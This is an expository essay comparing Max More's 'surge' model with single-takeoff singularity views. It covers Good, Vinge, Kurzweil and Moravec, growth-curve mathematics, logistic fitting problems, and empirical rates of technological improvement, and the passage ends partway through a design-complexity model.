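# Surges or a Single Takeoff: Two Models of Technological Acceleration and the Gap Between Human-Level and Superhuman AI

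## Where the disagreement between surge and singularity began

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which minds more intelligent than any human take over invention, after which technical progress becomes far faster. People who expect one usually picture a single takeoff, in which machine intelligence improves itself, the other important technologies speed up along with it, and the world quickly becomes unrecognisable. Max More, a philosopher and an early advocate of transhumanism (the view that people should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human nature), has argued since 1998 that progress will come in surges instead. In a surge, a technology grows very fast for a while and then tails off, and other surges may come later.

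Much of the practical difference between these models is the length of time between the first AI that does intellectual work about as well as people and the first AI whose thinking is better in kind than any person's. If a single takeoff is coming, that interval may last days or months. If technology moves in surges, it could last decades, and people may be unable to name the date when everything changed.

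### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

The case for a runaway goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". But his machine is already superhuman when the explosion begins, so his argument leaves open how long it takes to get from a human-level machine to a superhuman one.

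Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, supplied the missing step in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993) wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human, "there is little doubt" that they can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. He made this claim in parentheses and gave no argument for it there.

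Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are awake and more intelligent than people. A large computer network and its users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. People and computers might become so closely connected that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so Vinge used that trend to estimate the date. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

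Vinge expected rapid change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because the world itself has to try out each variation. People can run the trial in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such trials at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and people, and would use some of that speed to create more intelligent successors even faster. He thought the change would probably outpace every earlier technical revolution and might surprise even the researchers who set it off. He imagined the world in a "Post-Human era" within "a month or two (or a day or two)". Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to point to, and an analogy of this kind makes a large jump in speed believable but gives no basis for deciding whether the jump would take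 two days or twenty years.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and most of the later argument depends on the difference. A weakly superhuman mind is of human quality but runs very fast. Vinge compared it to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers and so has nearly two years to plan an escape for every minute that passes for them. Strong superhumanity involves more than speed. Vinge found it hard to say exactly what it would be like, so he asked whether a dog whose brain was sped up until it had lived through ten centuries of experience would understand anything that only people understand. If it would not, speeding up a human mind may never produce a strongly superhuman one either.

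Vinge did not treat the singularity as certain, and his essay, which founded that view, also describes a surge that flattens. Some researchers at the time conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which would have meant that the computers of 1992 were as much as ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) less powerful than a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required. People would enjoy a golden age of powerful devices, but progress would end.

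Vinge's 1993 essay does not use the terms "soft takeoff" and "hard takeoff", now the usual shorthand for the speed of the change. He was using them by 1998 and defined them in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may still disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors. Vinge considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and compared it to an avalanche or an earthquake, an event quite possibly beyond any rational planning.

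### More's two assumptions

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine the idea properly. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) he invited 34 people to write comments. Thirteen did so, Vinge responded to them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list. More was one of the thirteen. He picked out two assumptions in Vinge's scenario:

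1. If AI reaches the human level, superintelligence will follow quickly and almost automatically.
2. Once intelligence greater than human exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks, and the old rules will cease to apply.

More said his doubts were the opposite of most people's. Vinge's audiences tended to doubt human-level AI but accept the next step easily. More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, and he granted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily, since engineers could speed up the processing. He doubted that strong superhumanity would follow from that, because faster thinking does not by itself produce better ideas about intelligence. He wrote that enormous improvements might take "years or decades or even centuries". He gave no calculation for that range, which is so wide that it is more useful as a reason to doubt Vinge's timescale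 of days and months than as a forecast.

More was firmer about how fast the world would change, concluding, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." Even if a mind well beyond the human level appeared suddenly, he argued, it would still have to work through people, companies and physical equipment that move at their own pace, so its effects would be continuous. He thought much would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people; one or a few would not speed up the economy all that much. He thought superintelligence would most likely come from a closer integration of people and machines, which could spread widely and speed up change without making the curve anywhere near vertical.

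Vinge's answer was friendly, brief and somewhat beside the point. On the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, Vinge observed that More found it harder to believe than most people did. He then used the space to describe a world in which even human-level AI never arrives. The obstacle in this world is a rule that he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Written as a formula,

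E = k × log H,

where E is the effectiveness of the software, H that of the hardware and k a constant. Each doubling of H then adds the same fixed amount, k × log 2, to E. If hardware doubled every two years, it would grow exponentially while software crept up in a straight line. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, only that analysts in 2050 might look back and use something like it to explain why no singularity had happened. The example has some bearing on More's position all the same, since it describes a surge in one technology that a neighbouring technology fails to match.

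Vinge still expected the transition to be "superfast", but he added that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer, and I hope for one". In a reply to another commentator, he described the kind of race he feared, in which two states compete to build a military superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed will win permanently. He thought that both sides would take very big chances in the final hours, and that this might be a real extinction event. Vinge therefore hoped for roughly the future that More predicted, but disagreed with him about whether it was likely.

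### What More meant by a surge

In 1998 "surge" meant little beyond fast change that stops short of a singularity. More developed the idea over the next fourteen years, and its meaning shifted.

His first fuller account came in an exchange with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity. More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, discussed three meanings of the word. One is a wall or "prediction horizon", a time beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Some people give it a date, sometimes around 2035, while others expect it to recede as they approach it. Another is the AI-Singularity, which More associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In this version, superintelligent AI "immediately follows from human-level AI" and leaves people behind, so anyone who adopts this meaning accepts the first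 of More's two assumptions by definition. The third is the singularity as surge, a historically brief but continuous passage from the human condition to a posthuman one.

More expected the surge, in which the rate of change would not come near infinity and people could be at different stages of the passage at the same time. He thought it fairly likely that very long lives would arrive before superintelligence, an early suggestion that the technologies would not all advance at the same pace. He placed the passage no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

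Kurzweil largely agreed. He said his own laws of technological evolution implied "at least" a surge in the first half of the century. He thought a wall would require infinite change, whereas exponential growth never becomes infinite and only looks that way to someone who cannot keep up with it. They came closer to disagreeing about the interval between human-level and superhuman AI. More accepted that computers would probably match the brain's raw power by about 2030, but he was not yet convinced that this would immediately lead to superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil replied that scientists would understand the human brain well enough by 2029 to recreate its mental powers. His reply addressed reaching the human level but left More's question about what happens next where Good had left it in 1965.

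By 2009, More wanted a sharper distinction between the two ideas. He worried that Kurzweil's success had reduced discussion to a choice between believing in the singularity and rejecting it. His blog post *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009) describes five levels of change. Each level has two types, depending on whether events emerge from many separate choices or from central direction, which makes ten scenarios.

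| Level | Course of technology | More's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regression | Civilisation loses or gives up technology | Voluntary abandonment; a global war or theocracy |
| 2. Stationary | Technology stays where it is | Europe from about 500 to 1000 |
| 3. Linear | Slow, steady advance | The futures in most science fiction |
| 4. Surge | Exponential advance at some times and in many fields, with slowdowns between | Faster change from 2010 to 2060 than from 1960 to 2010 |
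| 5. Singularity | Growth faster than exponential, or a sudden arrival of superintelligence | A "friendly" superintelligence of the kind that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to design |

More intended these as scenarios for planning and gave them no probabilities. He and Kurzweil had agreed on the word "surge" but expected different curves, a difference that the 2002 exchange had left vague and the top of More's ladder makes clear. Kurzweil had described his surge as a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and More's ladder puts double-exponential progress at level 5. More's surge pauses and restarts, and he listed slow adoption, organisational inertia and regulation among the forces that might hold it back.

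The main objection behind the multiple-surge model appears in *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), a post on the technology blog 33rd Square. More calls the singularity "a little bit too 'singular'" because it seems to assume that all the different technologies "converge and take off all at the same pace". He thinks a surge is more likely, or "maybe a series of surges", and defines a surge as "a rapid increase in the growth rate of a technology" that later tails off or flattens. This describes a burst of growth in a particular technology, whereas the surge of 2002 was a single transition in the whole human condition. The wording calls for some caution because 33rd Square took it from another outlet, Exponential Times, and gives no date or setting for it. More's own 2009 post supports the idea of slowing down and surging again but does not contain the objection about a common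 pace.

That charge fits Kurzweil better than Vinge. In 2002 Kurzweil pointed to simultaneous exponential trends in computing power, bandwidth, miniaturisation, brain research and the size of the economy. Vinge remarked in 1998 that engineers use their big wins in computer logic to make up for poor progress in batteries, which suggests he did not think everything advances in step. On his account, a single technology, machine intelligence, has to take off first, and the others speed up afterwards because superhuman minds are working on them. More also said that the singularity's curves go vertical and reach an infinite rate of change in a finite time, but Vinge repeatedly denied that anything in his version becomes infinite.

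### Three questions under one word

More came to think that the word itself caused the confusion. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, written after Vinge's death in March 2024, More (2024) said that the singularity "is really several concepts", and in 2025 he began a series of essays on the subject in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. Yudkowsky had reached a similar view. In an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, he divided talk of the singularity into three schools, which were accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. A reference entry on the forum LessWrong matches these to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. The dispute has also reached academic philosophy. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the idea of self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests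 on growth assumptions without enough support.

Someone can agree with one school on one point and with another on the next, so sorting the claims is more helpful than sorting people into schools. The argument between More and his opponents contains three claims.

- **Do technologies share a pace?** This is the target of More's complaint of 2012. The answer could be no even if AI itself improves explosively.
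- **How long is the interval?** This is the first assumption of 1998. It concerns machine minds only, and a very short interval would not by itself show that medicine or energy was speeding up.
- **How fast does the world change afterwards?** This is the second assumption of 1998. More thought the change would be gradual even if superintelligence arrived suddenly, so he did not take the length of the interval to decide the matter.

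The usual vocabulary blurs these distinctions. When Vinge asked how long "the transition through the Singularity" would take, he gave the growth of the machines and the transformation of the world a single timescale. "Hard takeoff" can therefore mean that both are fast, which leaves critics who doubt only one of them without a term for their position.

Kurzweil accepts a broadly shared acceleration but rejects both an immediate leap from human-level to superhuman AI and a world remade within days. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and a singularity, in which people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, only by 2045. That gap of sixteen years is much longer than Vinge's month or two, and Vinge himself listed Kurzweil among the writers who expect a soft takeoff. The dates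 do not give the exact interval between human-level and superhuman AI, however. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to match human intelligence and then "soar past it", so a strongly superhuman machine could arrive well before the merger of 2045.

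## The growth curves behind the two models

Vinge's month or two and Kurzweil's longer transition depend partly on how much each gain in machine intelligence speeds up the next one. A short equation makes that assumption explicit. If I is the level of machine intelligence on some numerical scale and t is time in years, then

dI/dt = k × I^p,

where dI/dt is the rate at which I rises, k sets the general pace and p measures the feedback. At p = 0, better machines do nothing to speed up progress. At p = 1, a machine twice as capable gains points on the scale twice as fast, and at p = 2 four times as fast. (Economists estimate a related number, the returns to research, which has the same turning point at 1.) Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, uses this equation for the growth of knowledge and finds that several models with very different stories behind them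 behave in much the same way.

### Feedback below, at and above 1

Starting from I = 1, the equation has three kinds of solution:

- **p below 1:** I = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p)). This is power-law growth, in which each doubling takes longer than the last.
- **p equal to 1:** I = e^(kt). This is exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.
- **p above 1:** I = 1/[1 − (p − 1)kt]^(1/(p − 1)). This is hyperbolic growth. The doubling time keeps shrinking, and the formula reaches infinity at the finite date t = 1/[(p − 1)k].

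Suppose I = 1 is the human level and I = 100 is strongly superhuman. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and no single scale can capture a difference in kind like the one in Vinge's example of the dog. With k = 0.5 a year, all three curves start at the human level and initially rise at the same rate, half a point a year. They differ only in their feedback.

| Feedback | Curve | After 1 year | After 3 years | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 50 to 100 | Interval (1 to 100) |
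|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | Power law | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.7 years | 11.7 years | 36 years |
| p = 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 4.48 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 9.2 years |
| p = 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 1.78 | 16 | 1.2 years | 2 months | 3.6 years |

The longest interval is ten times the shortest, yet after a year the highest curve is only 14 per cent above the lowest. In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because nobody knows k in advance. With a slightly different k for each curve, all three could pass through exactly 1.65 after one year, and the intervals would still be about 32, 9 and 4 years.

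Even the hyperbolic curve is far slower than Vinge expected. The interval is inversely proportional to k, so with p = 1.5, an interval of two months requires a k of about 11 a year instead of 0.5. The first human-level machine would have to add another human level's worth of ability every month or so from the day it arrived. A very short interval therefore requires a fast start (high k) or extremely strong feedback (high p), and Good's argument about machines designing better machines doesn't include a value for either.

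No real quantity becomes infinite, and some theorists have used this to rule out p above 1. In an argument Sandberg describes, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen point out that knowledge becomes infinite on some future date if p is above 1, and must have started from zero on some past date if p is below 1. Only p = 1 avoids both, so they concluded that knowledge grows exponentially. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also produces infinities, which mark the limits of where it applies. Human population followed a hyperbola closely until about 1970 and then dropped below it. For the single-takeoff model, the equation only has to hold until I reaches 100, which in the example happens about five months before the formula reaches infinity.

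### A surge and its ceiling

More's surges flatten, so they need a different equation. The standard one is the logistic,

dI/dt = k × I × (1 − I/L),

where L is the ceiling. While I is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth in points per year peaks at the inflection, when I is half of L, and then slows as I approaches the ceiling.

In *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996) describe a logistic curve by its ceiling, its midpoint and the time it takes to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling. For the rise in Norwegian life expectancy at birth, they found a ceiling of 39 extra years, a midpoint in 1930 and a climb time of 113 years. They were much less confident about total population, because its limits depend on technology and keep shifting.

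If machine intelligence has a ceiling of 20 and k stays at 0.5 a year, it reaches 1.60 after one year, between the power-law curve and the exponential. It passes its inflection point just before year 6 and reaches 18 soon after year 10. It never reaches 100, so superhuman AI requires a second surge.

Suppose the second surge adds another 180 points at the same k. If its midpoint falls in year 15, the total reaches 100 after about 14.6 years. With a midpoint in year 30 this takes 29.6 years, and with one in year 60 it takes 59.6. In the year-30 case, the total is nearly flat from year 12 to year 20, staying between 19 and 22, far above the human level. We can't predict from the first surge when the second will begin, so More had good reason to be vague in 1998, when he allowed years, decades or centuries for the step to strong superhumanity.

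### How surges can add up to a smooth curve

Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, modelled systems that go through two logistic phases, either overlapping or one after the other. In 1999 Meyer, Yung and Ausubel extended the idea to any number of phases under the name loglet analysis. The total is a sum of logistic curves,

I(t) = L₁/(1 + e^(−k₁(t − m₁))) + L₂/(1 + e^(−k₂(t − m₂))) + …,

in which each surge has its own ceiling L, pace k and midpoint m. According to *Triple Helix synergy and patent dynamics* (2024), which offers a complementary method, the 1999 technique examines both the data series and its first differences, meaning the change from each period to the next. A surge appears in the differences as a hump.

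*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) applies a sum of this kind to the history of AI. Before fitting the curve, it hypothesizes that each generation of technology reaches a bottleneck and that a theoretical breakthrough then restarts growth. This is almost exactly More's picture. Because the paper starts from that hypothesis, a good fit would show only that surges can describe the record, and a single continuous curve might also describe it.

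Surges that follow one another closely can be impossible to see in the total. Suppose surges have been arriving for a long time, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last and a midpoint 4.6 years later. Each has a k of 1 a year, so it takes 4.4 years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. Although every technology in the series stalls completely, the sum of the surges stays within 6 per cent of an exponential with a growth rate of 0.5 a year. It takes 9.2 years to rise a hundredfold, the same as the p = 1 curve in the table. Plateaus appear in the total if the gaps between surges lengthen.

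If the gaps shorten, the total grows faster than exponentially. Sandberg reports that François Meyer and Jacques Vallee argued in 1975 that progress in power, speed, typesetting and other fields had probably been hyperbolic, and that the hyperbola consisted of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies. He also describes a model of cities in which growth runs short of resources and collapses unless the city innovates in time. Each innovation delays the collapse for less time than the one before. As long as the innovations keep coming, the successive surges approach a finite-time singularity.

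Surges in individual technologies are compatible with a takeoff in technology as a whole. Kurzweil holds that a particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, gives exponential growth only until it exhausts its potential, after which a new method takes over. He and More both expect growth in individual technologies to level off, but Kurzweil assumes that a successor always arrives in time to keep overall growth exponential.

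### Kurzweil's law and Moravec's objection

Kurzweil calls his general claim the law of accelerating returns: each stage of technology provides more powerful tools for building the next. In the 2002 exchange between More and Kurzweil, he derived it from three quantities: V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys; W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers; and time. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge,

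V = c₁ × W,

and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power,

dW/dt = c₂ × V.

Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ × W. This is the equation with p = 1, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially.

Kurzweil's data showed something faster. By his account, computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2002. To explain this he added N, the amount the world spends on computing, and assumed that it grows exponentially by itself. Knowledge then follows

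dW/dt = c₁c₂ × N × W,

so its growth rate rises exponentially along with N. This is his double exponential. The general solution printed in the exchange contains a slip, since it simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises only in a straight line. The equations themselves do give a true double exponential, and so does the formula that he matched to the computing data:

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

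The curve gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. Kurzweil put the human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which the curve reaches around 2023. He put ten billion brains at 2 × 10²⁶, which it reaches around 2049. The curve rises from one brain to a hundred in about six years.

Those six years are for hardware alone. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled roughly every year. At that pace, software productivity takes 40 years to grow a hundredfold. Programmers' productivity is a poor measure of how intelligent their programs are, but the comparison shows how much his timetable depends on the assumption that cheap hardware is enough.

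In a 1999 email, Moravec told Kurzweil that the assumption V = c₁ × W was too pessimistic because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If one discovery halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the computation a chip performs, together they give a factor of four. Computing power would then grow exponentially with knowledge, V = e^W, while knowledge would still grow at a rate proportional to V. Without the constants, this gives dV/dt = V², or p = 2. The solution is V = −1/t, where t rises from negative values to zero. V grows very slowly at first, looks roughly exponential around t = −1, and becomes infinite at t = 0.

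Moravec then weakened his assumption, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computation. His model still produced a singularity with V = e^√W. The singularity disappeared only when he returned to V = W, and he placed the boundary somewhere between V = W and V = W². An example from Sandberg shows how small a change can produce a singularity. If knowledge X grows at a rate of X × (1 + log X), it follows a double exponential and stays finite at every date, but if the logarithm is squared, X becomes infinite at a finite date.

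Kurzweil found that he could get a finite-time singularity without Moravec's assumption. If spending on computers grows in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as W², which is fast enough to produce one. Sandberg thinks this is more natural than assuming that spending grows exponentially on its own, because knowledge presumably makes the economy richer. He points out that any feedback from knowledge to spending would produce a finite-time singularity.

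Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that e^W was too optimistic and W too pessimistic, and Kurzweil concluded that the difference between a wall and a surge comes from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". He preferred the milder version because he doubted that information could become infinite. He said that his laws implied "at least" a surge in the sense that even his conservative equations accelerate, and slightly stronger ones diverge. His evidence cannot settle which equations are right because it records V over time, not how V depends on W, and nobody in the exchange had a measure of W.

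Physics limits growth of this kind. Sandberg notes that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light could reach a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time, so anything that needs matter and energy must eventually grow more slowly than an exponential. A ceiling on the growth of knowledge is less certain and may be remote. The physical bound on the information in a one-kilogram system a metre in size is about 10⁴³ bits. Every physical growth curve therefore has to bend, but the interval gets longer only if the bend comes before I reaches 100.

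### The two models among Sandberg's nine

Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use:

1. accelerating change
2. self-improving technology
3. an intelligence explosion
4. the emergence of superintelligence
5. a prediction horizon
6. a phase transition to new forms of organisation
7. a crisis brought on by growing complexity
8. an inflection point
9. literally infinite progress, which hardly anyone defends

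The single-takeoff model combines accelerating change, self-improving technology and an intelligence explosion. More's surge is closest to the inflection-point model, in which large-scale growth stops accelerating and starts to slow down. But that model has one logistic curve for technology as a whole, and therefore one inflection point, whereas More allows several. Hanson describes economic history as a sequence of growth modes, each much faster than the last. This is closer to a series of surges, and Sandberg says it is the only model with several singularities already in the past.

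Two other models in his survey are directly relevant to the gap between human-level and superhuman AI. In one, which he calls a linear takeover and traces to a sketch by Yudkowsky, machine intelligence improves at a constant rate from a very low starting point. Few people notice until it reaches the human range, which it passes through quickly because the range is narrow. Machines could therefore overtake people abruptly without any feedback (p = 0), so a sudden arrival would not by itself prove that an intelligence explosion had begun.

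The other model, published by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, starts when machines reach roughly human ability. Money buys computing power, which adds artificial researchers to a fixed community of human computer scientists, and a larger community makes computing power improve faster. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every four years at the start. If a year's spending at the starting price buys enough artificial researchers to match the whole human community, the model reaches infinity in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. The feedback has the same form in all three cases, so the length of a takeoff in this model depends heavily on the budget.

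Sandberg's firmest conclusion is that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. He also found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Most of the equations in his survey describe knowledge, population or output, so applying them to intelligence assumes that it grows in the same way.

### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

Fitting both kinds of curve to the record so far usually fails to show which model is right. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (a sigmoid is any S-shaped curve). Data from the early part of a logistic curve contain plenty of information about the growth rate k but almost none about the ceiling L, because the slowing term has hardly begun to act. Data from after the inflection fix the ceiling well but the early growth rate poorly. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty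 quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows with simulated data that the range of plausible ceilings is extremely wide without late observations.

Better measurement does not always help. Sandberg and colleagues construct a curve that grows exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Below that point, versions of the curve with different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not tell them apart. They also simulate two disease outbreaks with different levels of immunity and different incubation periods. The case counts are the same for 18 days and then diverge sharply. The same difficulty arises when a technology has spread only among its keenest early users, if later users behave differently.

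Forecasters who fit S-curves also tend to err low, placing the inflection close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasts put the peak only slightly ahead, but production kept rising. A July 2020 paper predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times higher. For ordinary logistic growth, Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound. Anyone who predicts that a technology is about to level off, including supporters of the multiple-surge model, should be especially careful.

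Knowledge from outside the data, such as the growth rate, improves an estimate of a logistic curve's ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues ran 500 trials on a curve with a true ceiling of 1, each time using five noisy readings from before the inflection point. Their average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to infer the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. Any single estimate was much less certain than these averages suggest.

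Even a complete record can mislead people about how many surges it contains. *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function* (2024) breaks down a single Gompertz curve, an S-curve that begins to slow earlier than a logistic does, into logistic waves. Three waves reproduce it with an R² of 0.9998, where 1 is a perfect match, so an analyst could easily report three surges in a process that had only one. An analyst could just as easily mistake several surges for a single exponential, because the tenfold surges described earlier add up to something very close to one. A close fit to past data, including the steep trend lines of recent AI progress, is therefore weak evidence for either model unless we also know something about what drives the growth and what could stop it.

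## Whether technologies improve at a common pace

More objected in 2012 that the singularity seems to require every technology to take off at the same pace. Engineers and economists have measured how fast many technologies improve, mostly with data from before AI could have driven that improvement. The rates differ enormously, but they are steadier than More's picture of surges suggests.

### What the cost records show

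Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly inflation-adjusted unit costs for 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years and used them to test six proposed laws of progress. They fitted each law to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with later costs.

Two of the laws matter here. Moore's law, generalised from computer chips, has cost falling by a constant percentage every year:

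cost = a × e^(−mt),

where t is time in years and m is the rate of improvement. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, relates cost to x, the total number of units produced so far:

cost = b × x^(−w).

Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. It gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested the two and also found Wright's law only slightly ahead. Nagy and colleagues found that computer hardware follows the same kind of curve as beer or offshore gas pipelines, but moves along it much faster.

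Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used similar data on 66 technologies and treated each one as a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + μ + shock.

The drift μ is a technology's average yearly change, and it differs between technologies. The shocks are random and add up over time, because the equation has no term that returns a technology to its old trend or moves it towards the pace of other technologies. The table converts some of the estimates of μ into percentages.

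| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months |
| Solar modules | 10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 9 years |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years |

Twenty years at these averages would make transistors about 22,000 times cheaper and solar modules about seven times cheaper. The full spread is wider, because Farmer and Lafond wanted to forecast improving technologies and dropped the 13 of their 66 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including crude oil, cane sugar, maize and nuclear electricity.

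The data have weaknesses. Both teams took whatever records they could find, so industrial chemicals are heavily represented, and many of the chemical series stop around 1972 because they come from a book published that year. Unit cost also misses changes in quality, such as how much better television sets became between 1960 and 2010. But measuring quality better would do little to close the gap between transistors and milk.

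The technologies that improve fastest also improve most erratically. For DNA sequencing, the typical yearly shock is about as large as the average yearly improvement, so Farmer and Lafond's model implies that costs would not fall in roughly one year in six. A year or two without progress in a fast-improving technology is therefore poor evidence that its surge has ended.

### Different rates, but few plateaus

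More's claim that technologies improve at different paces fits these records well, but his claim that each burst of growth tails off fits them less well. Farmer and Lafond found several clear breaks in trend, but the breaks were not large or common enough to spoil forecasts that extended past trends.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, go further and argue that S-curves describe only short stretches of a technology's history. Improvement looks exponential over the long term if one tracks the best performance anyone has achieved, rather than a single company's products. They cite Rebecca Henderson's study of the optical equipment that prints circuits on chips. The equipment's performance seemed to flatten, then began improving again.

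This is weaker evidence against the multiple-surge model than it seems. Singh and colleagues define a technology broadly, as everything that performs the same function using the same body of knowledge, so one method can stall and another replace it without a visible break in the record, just as a series of logistic curves can add up to an exponential. Most of the cost series are also too short to contain a complete surge. Farmer and Lafond note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over longer spans, so they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

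### Estimates for the whole patent system

Researchers have good long-run measurements for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15 per cent of US patents. Singh and colleagues set out to estimate improvement rates for the rest.

Singh and colleagues began with about 5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. Examiners had filed each patent under both an American and an international classification. Wherever an American class and an international class shared enough patents, they treated the overlap as a technology. This gave 1,757 technologies covering 97 per cent of the patents.

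They then scored each patent's centrality from 0 to 1, based on how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Among the 30 technologies with known rates, those with more central patents had improved faster. In the fitted equation, every extra 0.1 of average centrality multiplies the yearly rate of improvement by about 1.9. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to estimate the rates of all 1,757 technologies.

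More than 60 per cent of the technologies improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year, and nearly 83 per cent by less than 25 per cent. The mean is 19 per cent, raised by a small group of very fast technologies, and the standard deviation is 26 percentage points. The slowest technology is mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 1.9 per cent a year, and the fastest is the management of computer networks, at 229 per cent. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change* gives a slightly narrower range for the later published version, from 2 to 216 per cent.

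Semiconductor devices improve by an estimated 43 per cent a year, which doubles their performance in less than two years, while pharmaceuticals improve by 7 per cent a year and take about ten years to double. Rates can also differ widely within one machine, as internal combustion engines improve by 14 per cent a year and the software that controls them by 176 per cent.

All these figures are predicted from citations, and the highest are the least reliable because few long performance records exist for software. The general pattern is more reliable, since the spread of the figures resembles the one Farmer and Lafond found in actual costs.

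Only 201 of the 1,757 technologies improve faster than integrated circuits. More than half of these belong to computing and communications, a category that contains a tenth of all the technologies. The trends Kurzweil presented in 2002, in computing power, bandwidth and miniaturisation, all come from the fast end of the range. They are good evidence that information technologies accelerate together, but weak evidence about drugs, engines or buildings.

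### Why some technologies improve slowly

One explanation is that some designs are harder to change than others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. The parts depend on one another, so a change to one forces changes to others. An attempt at innovation has four steps:

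1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that a change to it would affect, including the part itself.
3. Draw new costs for these parts at random.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise keep the old design.

Suppose each new cost is a random number between 0 and 1. A part that can change on its own and now costs 0.1 will improve on one attempt in ten. If three parts have to change together and now cost 0.1 in total, their new costs must add up to less than 0.1, which happens on only one attempt in 6,000. As costs fall, improvements become rarer in both cases, but much more quickly for the linked parts.

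After many attempts, cost follows a power law,

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)),

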